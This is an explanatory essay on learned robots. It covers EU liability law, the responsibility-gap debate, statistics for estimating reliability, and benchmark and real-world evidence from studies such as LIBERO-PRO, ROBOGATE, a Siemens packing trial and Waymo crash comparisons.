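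Someone who changes a machine, even purely digitally, takes on the manufacturer's duties if the manufacturer did not plan the change and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs new protective measures. A factory that retrains its own robot could therefore legally become the robot's manufacturer. But a manufacturer that foresaw the learning and assessed its risks can let it continue, so much depends on how precisely anyone can predict what a robot will learn.

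A separate law, the EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), covers compensation for people harmed by products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if nobody proves they were careless. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affected it.

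Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new Directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. It also lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. This should help someone injured by a robot whose neural network nobody can interpret. The Directive does not cover property used only for professional purposes, so a factory could not use it to claim for a pallet of cracked phones.

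### The responsibility gap

Compensation doesn't settle who was to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm, sometimes nobody is to blame. On the usual view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The maker of a hand-programmed machine meets this condition because it wrote the machine's rules. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules as it works, so its maker can no longer predict what it will do, and its operator never could. Matthias concluded that if such a machine injures someone, it would be unjust to blame the maker or the operator, and the machine itself can't bear responsibility.

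The main reply is that people still choose to use an unpredictable machine, and they decide where it operates, what it may learn, what limits it has and when to switch it off. Someone who releases a machine whose behaviour they can't foresee is responsible for taking that risk, much as the owner of a dangerous animal is. The philosopher Deborah Johnson adds in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a gap in responsibility would result from the way people arrange responsibility, not from the technology, so they can arrange it differently. The Product Liability Directive does something similar for compensation by keeping manufacturers liable, in its preamble, when they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour.

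The reply works best when somebody ignored a known risk. It is weaker when a company tested carefully, set sensible limits and still failed to foresee a rare fault, because people aren't usually to blame for taking a reasonable risk. People accept that some accidents are nobody's fault, but Matthias worries that learning machines would make such accidents much more common.

At Waymo, the gap was widest in September 2025, if the company had no reason to expect that better predictions would make cars drive past school buses. By late November, Waymo knew about the fault, and the school district had told it that the violations were continuing. Keeping the cars running during school hours was then a human decision, whatever the software was doing.

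## How reliable are learned robots, and how can anyone tell?

The decision to keep using a robot that has made mistakes depends on how often it fails and how much harm its failures do. Engineers usually have to estimate both from far fewer attempts than the robot will make in its first month of work.

### What 118 successes in 120 trials prove

After fleet practice, the phone-packing policy succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, or 98.3%. Its true success rate may be different, because a somewhat worse policy can have a lucky day. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is

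$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured success rate, $n$ is the number of trials and $z=1.96$. For 118 successes in 120 trials, the range is 94.1% to 99.5%.

If the robot packs 500 phones in a working day, the measured rate means about 8 failures, but the range runs from 2 to 29. One person could deal with 2 failures between other jobs, but 29 would mean one about every 16 minutes in an eight-hour day.

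A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003,$$

so a robot that never failed in 1,000 trials may still fail 3 times in 1,000, or 1.5 times a day. As a shortcut, engineers can divide 3 by the number of trials without a failure.

Suppose a factory will accept one failure a year. At 500 tasks a day and 250 working days a year, that is one failure in 125,000 tasks, and the robot would need 375,000 successes in a row to demonstrate that rate. At 50 seconds per task, the test would take 217 days without a break. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 593,000 attempts.

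These figures are valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the real job. The fleet study ran its 120 trials on two robots, so if robots differ from one another, the uncertainty is greater than the formula gives. The range also accounts only for chance variation between trials, not for changes in conditions such as a new phone model or a table in direct sunlight.

### Why rare harm needs so much evidence

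Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were then dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no more deadly, it would have to drive

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

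Less severe harm is much quicker to measure. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough, and the hundred cars could drive that in about two months. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods besides test driving to establish safety before cars went on sale.

The same problem arises in a factory. If people will tolerate one crushed hand per million tasks, a robot needs to complete three million tasks without one to show that it meets this limit. That would take a single packing robot 24 years, or a fleet of 96 about 63 working days. But the fleet's policy changes as the robots practise, so evidence about last month's policy applies only partly to this month's.

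### Moving the salad dressing

Researchers mostly compare policies on simulated benchmarks, where trials are easy to run. Several models succeed in more than 95% of attempts on LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark, but its test tasks are the same as its training tasks except for tiny changes in where objects start.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models by changing one thing at a time, such as an object's appearance, its position, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. Models that had scored above 90% scored almost zero when the objects' positions or the task changed. In one test, the instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot still reached for the place where it usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot picked up the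 bottle as usual.

*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) measured how far an object has to move before π0.5 fails. With 200 attempts at each distance, the success rate fell from 100% in the original position to 91% at 7 cm, 60% at 14 cm and 11% at 28 cm.

An overall score can hide this completely. OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall on LIBERO-PRO's public leaderboard, although it solved none of the tests that moved objects or changed the task. Its points came mainly from tests where a memorised movement still works. The leaderboard may also understate some models' abilities, because the usual test programs give the policy the old instruction while checking for the new goal. In one informal retest that gave the right instruction, π0.5 scored 26% on the changed tasks, up from 4%.

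More varied data helps a lot. Singh and Kanjilal, who work for a robotics company, generated about 130,000 demonstrations with the objects and furniture rearranged. Their policy still succeeded in 87% of attempts when the object moved 28 cm along one side of the table, but only 50% when it moved as far in the other direction. A larger version scored 0.73 in total, the best they report for a learned policy. All these results come from simulation.

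### Lights, cameras and starting positions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later ran the same test on its own version of a newer model, ABot-M0. The table gives success rates for two of the older models and the newer one.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
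| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 94.9% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 90.2% |
| Wording | 61.0% | 81.5% | 83.9% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 65.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60.8% |

Changed lighting is no longer much of a problem on this benchmark. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that it lowered π0.5's success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, and a model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded in 98.3% of attempts under changed lighting. Fei and colleagues attribute much of this resistance to wrist cameras, whose close-up view changes little when the room's lighting changes. Some models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts when the researchers blacked out the main camera.

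The robot's starting pose matters more. Even the model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* scored only 66.0% when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose. In a factory, this could happen if a technician parks the arm differently after maintenance.

Rewording instructions doesn't affect a model that ignores them, so the fairly good results for wording are less reassuring than they look. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero. These results fit what Jiang and colleagues found on real robots.

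### One model, several success rates

A published success rate applies to one particular trained network. Ma and colleagues tested this with LingBot-VLA 2.0 on RoboTwin, a benchmark of 50 simulated two-armed tasks. The developers' released network succeeded in 89.7% of 5,000 attempts. When Ma and colleagues did the last stage of training themselves, starting from the developers' general-purpose model, their network succeeded in 57.8%. On one task, placing cans in a plastic box, the released network succeeded in 89 of 100 attempts and theirs succeeded in 2.

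Their version was trained on about a tenth as many examples, which may explain the gap, but the batch size and other settings also differed. With another model, OpenWAM, they used about a sixth of the examples and reached 91.4%, close to the published 93.8%. A factory that trains a model on its own budget therefore can't assume it will match the published result.

Success rates also depend on the test conditions. *XPolicyLab* (2026), which describes shared software for testing robot policies, includes RoboTwin's leaderboard from August 2026. The top policy in tidy scenes succeeded in 77.8% of attempts there, but in only 1.9% in scenes with random variations. π0.5 came third in tidy scenes, with 70.7%, and succeeded in 46.0% of attempts in the varied ones. A buyer who looked only at the tidy-scene results would choose a policy that does much worse than π0.5 when scenes vary, as they do in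 almost any real workplace.

ABot-M0 scored 57.4% and 22.9% on that leaderboard. Ma and colleagues' version scored 85.9% and 85.1%, probably in part because they trained it on varied scenes. They warn against comparing their figures with leaderboard scores unless the test procedure is the same.

*XPolicyLab* also reports results on real robots, with ten trials per policy on each of 18 tasks. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials (95% confidence interval about 9% to 18%). These tasks are much harder than the LIBERO tasks, so the contrast with the 100% success rate on LIBERO doesn't measure the difference between simulation and reality. On the same project's simulated tasks, the highest success rate among the leading policies was only 14.9%.

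Averages within one test can be just as misleading. Ma and colleagues gave ABot-M0 1,000 sequences of five simulated tasks, and each sequence ended at the first failure. It succeeded in 89% of the tasks it reached but completed all five in only 57% of sequences, which is about what five tasks in a row at that rate would give ($0.894^5$). The 89% average also hides large differences between skills. ABot-M0 succeeded in 31% of attempts to push blocks to the right, 61% of attempts to push them to the left, and 94% of attempts at all other tasks.

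### A scripted robot scores 100%

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) compared learned policies with a hand-written program in 68 simulated scenes where a robot arm had to pick up and place an object. Some scenes were ordinary, while others had dim light, clutter, or heavy or transparent objects. The hand-written program succeeded in all 68 scenes, while seven learned policies, including π0, OpenVLA and two versions of GR00T N1.6, succeeded in none.

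Kim had trained one of those GR00T versions on data from the LIBERO benchmark, where it succeeded in 97.65% of attempts. In the new simulator, it missed the object every time. Kim concludes that a high benchmark score does not show that a policy is ready for industry.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison was uneven. The learned policies had to find the object in unfamiliar images, and the paper doesn't describe training them in the new simulator. A scripted controller of this kind normally receives the object's position directly from the simulator.

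A score of zero even in the easiest scenes could also come from a silent bug. Kim rules out a fault in the test software because the scripted controller worked. But that controller probably didn't use the code that passes images to the learned policies and converts their outputs into movements, so its success doesn't show that this code was correct. Kim suspects that the movements of one model, which collided with something in 66 of the 68 scenes, were scaled incorrectly.

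The scripted controller also has limits. It succeeded in only 33.3% of 10,000 attempts with the same type of arm when Kim widely varied friction, weight, size and other conditions. Success was below 10% with the most slippery objects and above 70% with the least slippery. A fixed script can therefore depend as much on familiar conditions as a learned policy does, though an engineer can at least list the conditions the script relies on.

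### Thirty bags in a bin

At the Siemens factory in Erlangen, the robot packed accessory bags in a test outside the laboratory. The engineers made the job as easy as they could by fixing the bin and the box in place, adding lights, and starting with tidy bags before moving on to scrambled piles. The policy had to reach 70% success in one round before they started the next.

For the final test, the robot had to empty a bin of 30 bags, with one minute for each attempt. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* says that success rates "did not meet expectations" but gives no figure. Its breakdown of causes fits 13 failures in each of the two hardest runs. If each run had about 30 attempts, the robot succeeded roughly 57% of the time, which would mean more than 200 failures in a day of 500 tasks. (The percentages would also fit 26 failures per run,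 which would be far worse.)

In 65% of the failed attempts, part of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, where it would stop the box from closing. In 23%, the robot picked up more than one bag because it could not detect where one transparent bag ended and the next began. The other faults were mainly poor grasps and bags only partly in the box. Some attempts had more than one fault.

The engineers traced many failures to cameras with a poor view. They had also given up on shaking the bag to settle its contents, because the policy has no memory and handles repeated movements poorly. Their recovery recordings may have been unrealistic too, since an operator had steered the robot into each bad position instead of waiting for the policy to reach one.

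All of these look like learned faults or hardware limits, and the paper doesn't attribute any failure to a programming error. It also doesn't report how a person or a hand-programmed robot did with the same bags.

Companies whose robots do paid work rarely publish enough data to fill this gap. Ambi Robotics' own figures suggest that its robots drop about 0.6% of packages. That is much better than the Siemens result, but these robots sort parcels rather than fit bags into a tight space.

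### Driverless taxis and human drivers

The largest body of evidence from public use comes from Waymo. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities. The study was peer-reviewed and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, but the team came from Waymo, so these are company figures.

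The cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 95% range is wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common, and injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were down 96%.

Critics mainly question the human baseline. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, so the team had to estimate how many were missing, and a higher estimate makes human drivers look worse. The reply is that serious injuries and crashes that set off an airbag are less likely to go unreported. The team didn't adjust the human figures for those crashes, and Waymo still did much better.

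Critics also point out that robotaxis drive in selected places. The study covered ordinary streets but not freeways, and the team adjusted the rates for human drivers to match the areas where Waymo drives most. This adjustment accounts for location but not fully for weather, time of day or type of trip.

Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new and well maintained, while the human average includes old cars and drunk drivers. Staff from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model cars driven by people. Like the human average, this newer-car baseline still includes drunk drivers, so it is suitable for judging whether robotaxis make the roads safer, but not whether they drive better than a sober, careful person.

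The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, average human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 54% chance of causing none over that distance. Crash figures also leave out violations that happen to hurt nobody, such as Waymo's illegal passes of school buses.

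On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets. That doesn't show how much of the difference comes from learning, because the cars also have sensors that people lack, detailed maps, remote assistants and probably a lot of hand-written software. To isolate the effect of learning, someone would have to compare them with a hand-programmed car that had the same sensors, maps and remote assistance.

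### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would give the learned robot, the hand-programmed robot and the person the same task in the same conditions. The objects would start in the same places, the order would be random, and the judges would not know who or what packed each box. The person would use their own hands, unlike the operators in the fleet study.

Both robots would also need comparable preparation. Engineers can tune a script for one table until it never fails there, and they can train a policy on that table too, so the test should include phones and positions that neither team saw beforehand.

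Comparing robots' reliability means considering how serious their failures are as well as how often they happen. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts a hand-programmed robot stops and calls for help 20 times, while a learned robot never stops but sends out 5 badly packed boxes. The learned robot has a quarter as many failures. But if a stop costs €1 and a bad box costs €30, the learned robot's failures cost €150 and the hand-programmed robot's cost €20. Injuries should be counted separately, because packing more boxes well doesn't make up for hurting someone.

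No published study seems to meet these conditions with real robots. Kim's study makes the comparison directly, but in simulation and on terms that favoured the script. Singh and Kanjilal compare their policy with ASPIRE, which uses a language model to write and debug a program for each task. ASPIRE did very well on the tests that moved objects or changed the task, and came close to full success with its strongest language model. In one set of tests, the two most successful language models needed about an hour and $12 to $18 per task. Singh and Kanjilal treat the comparison as only indicative because ASPIRE also received depth measurements and used its own layouts.

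A proper trial would be large but feasible. Engineers need about 2,300 attempts with each robot to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 98% of the time. At 50 seconds per attempt, that takes about 32 hours per robot.
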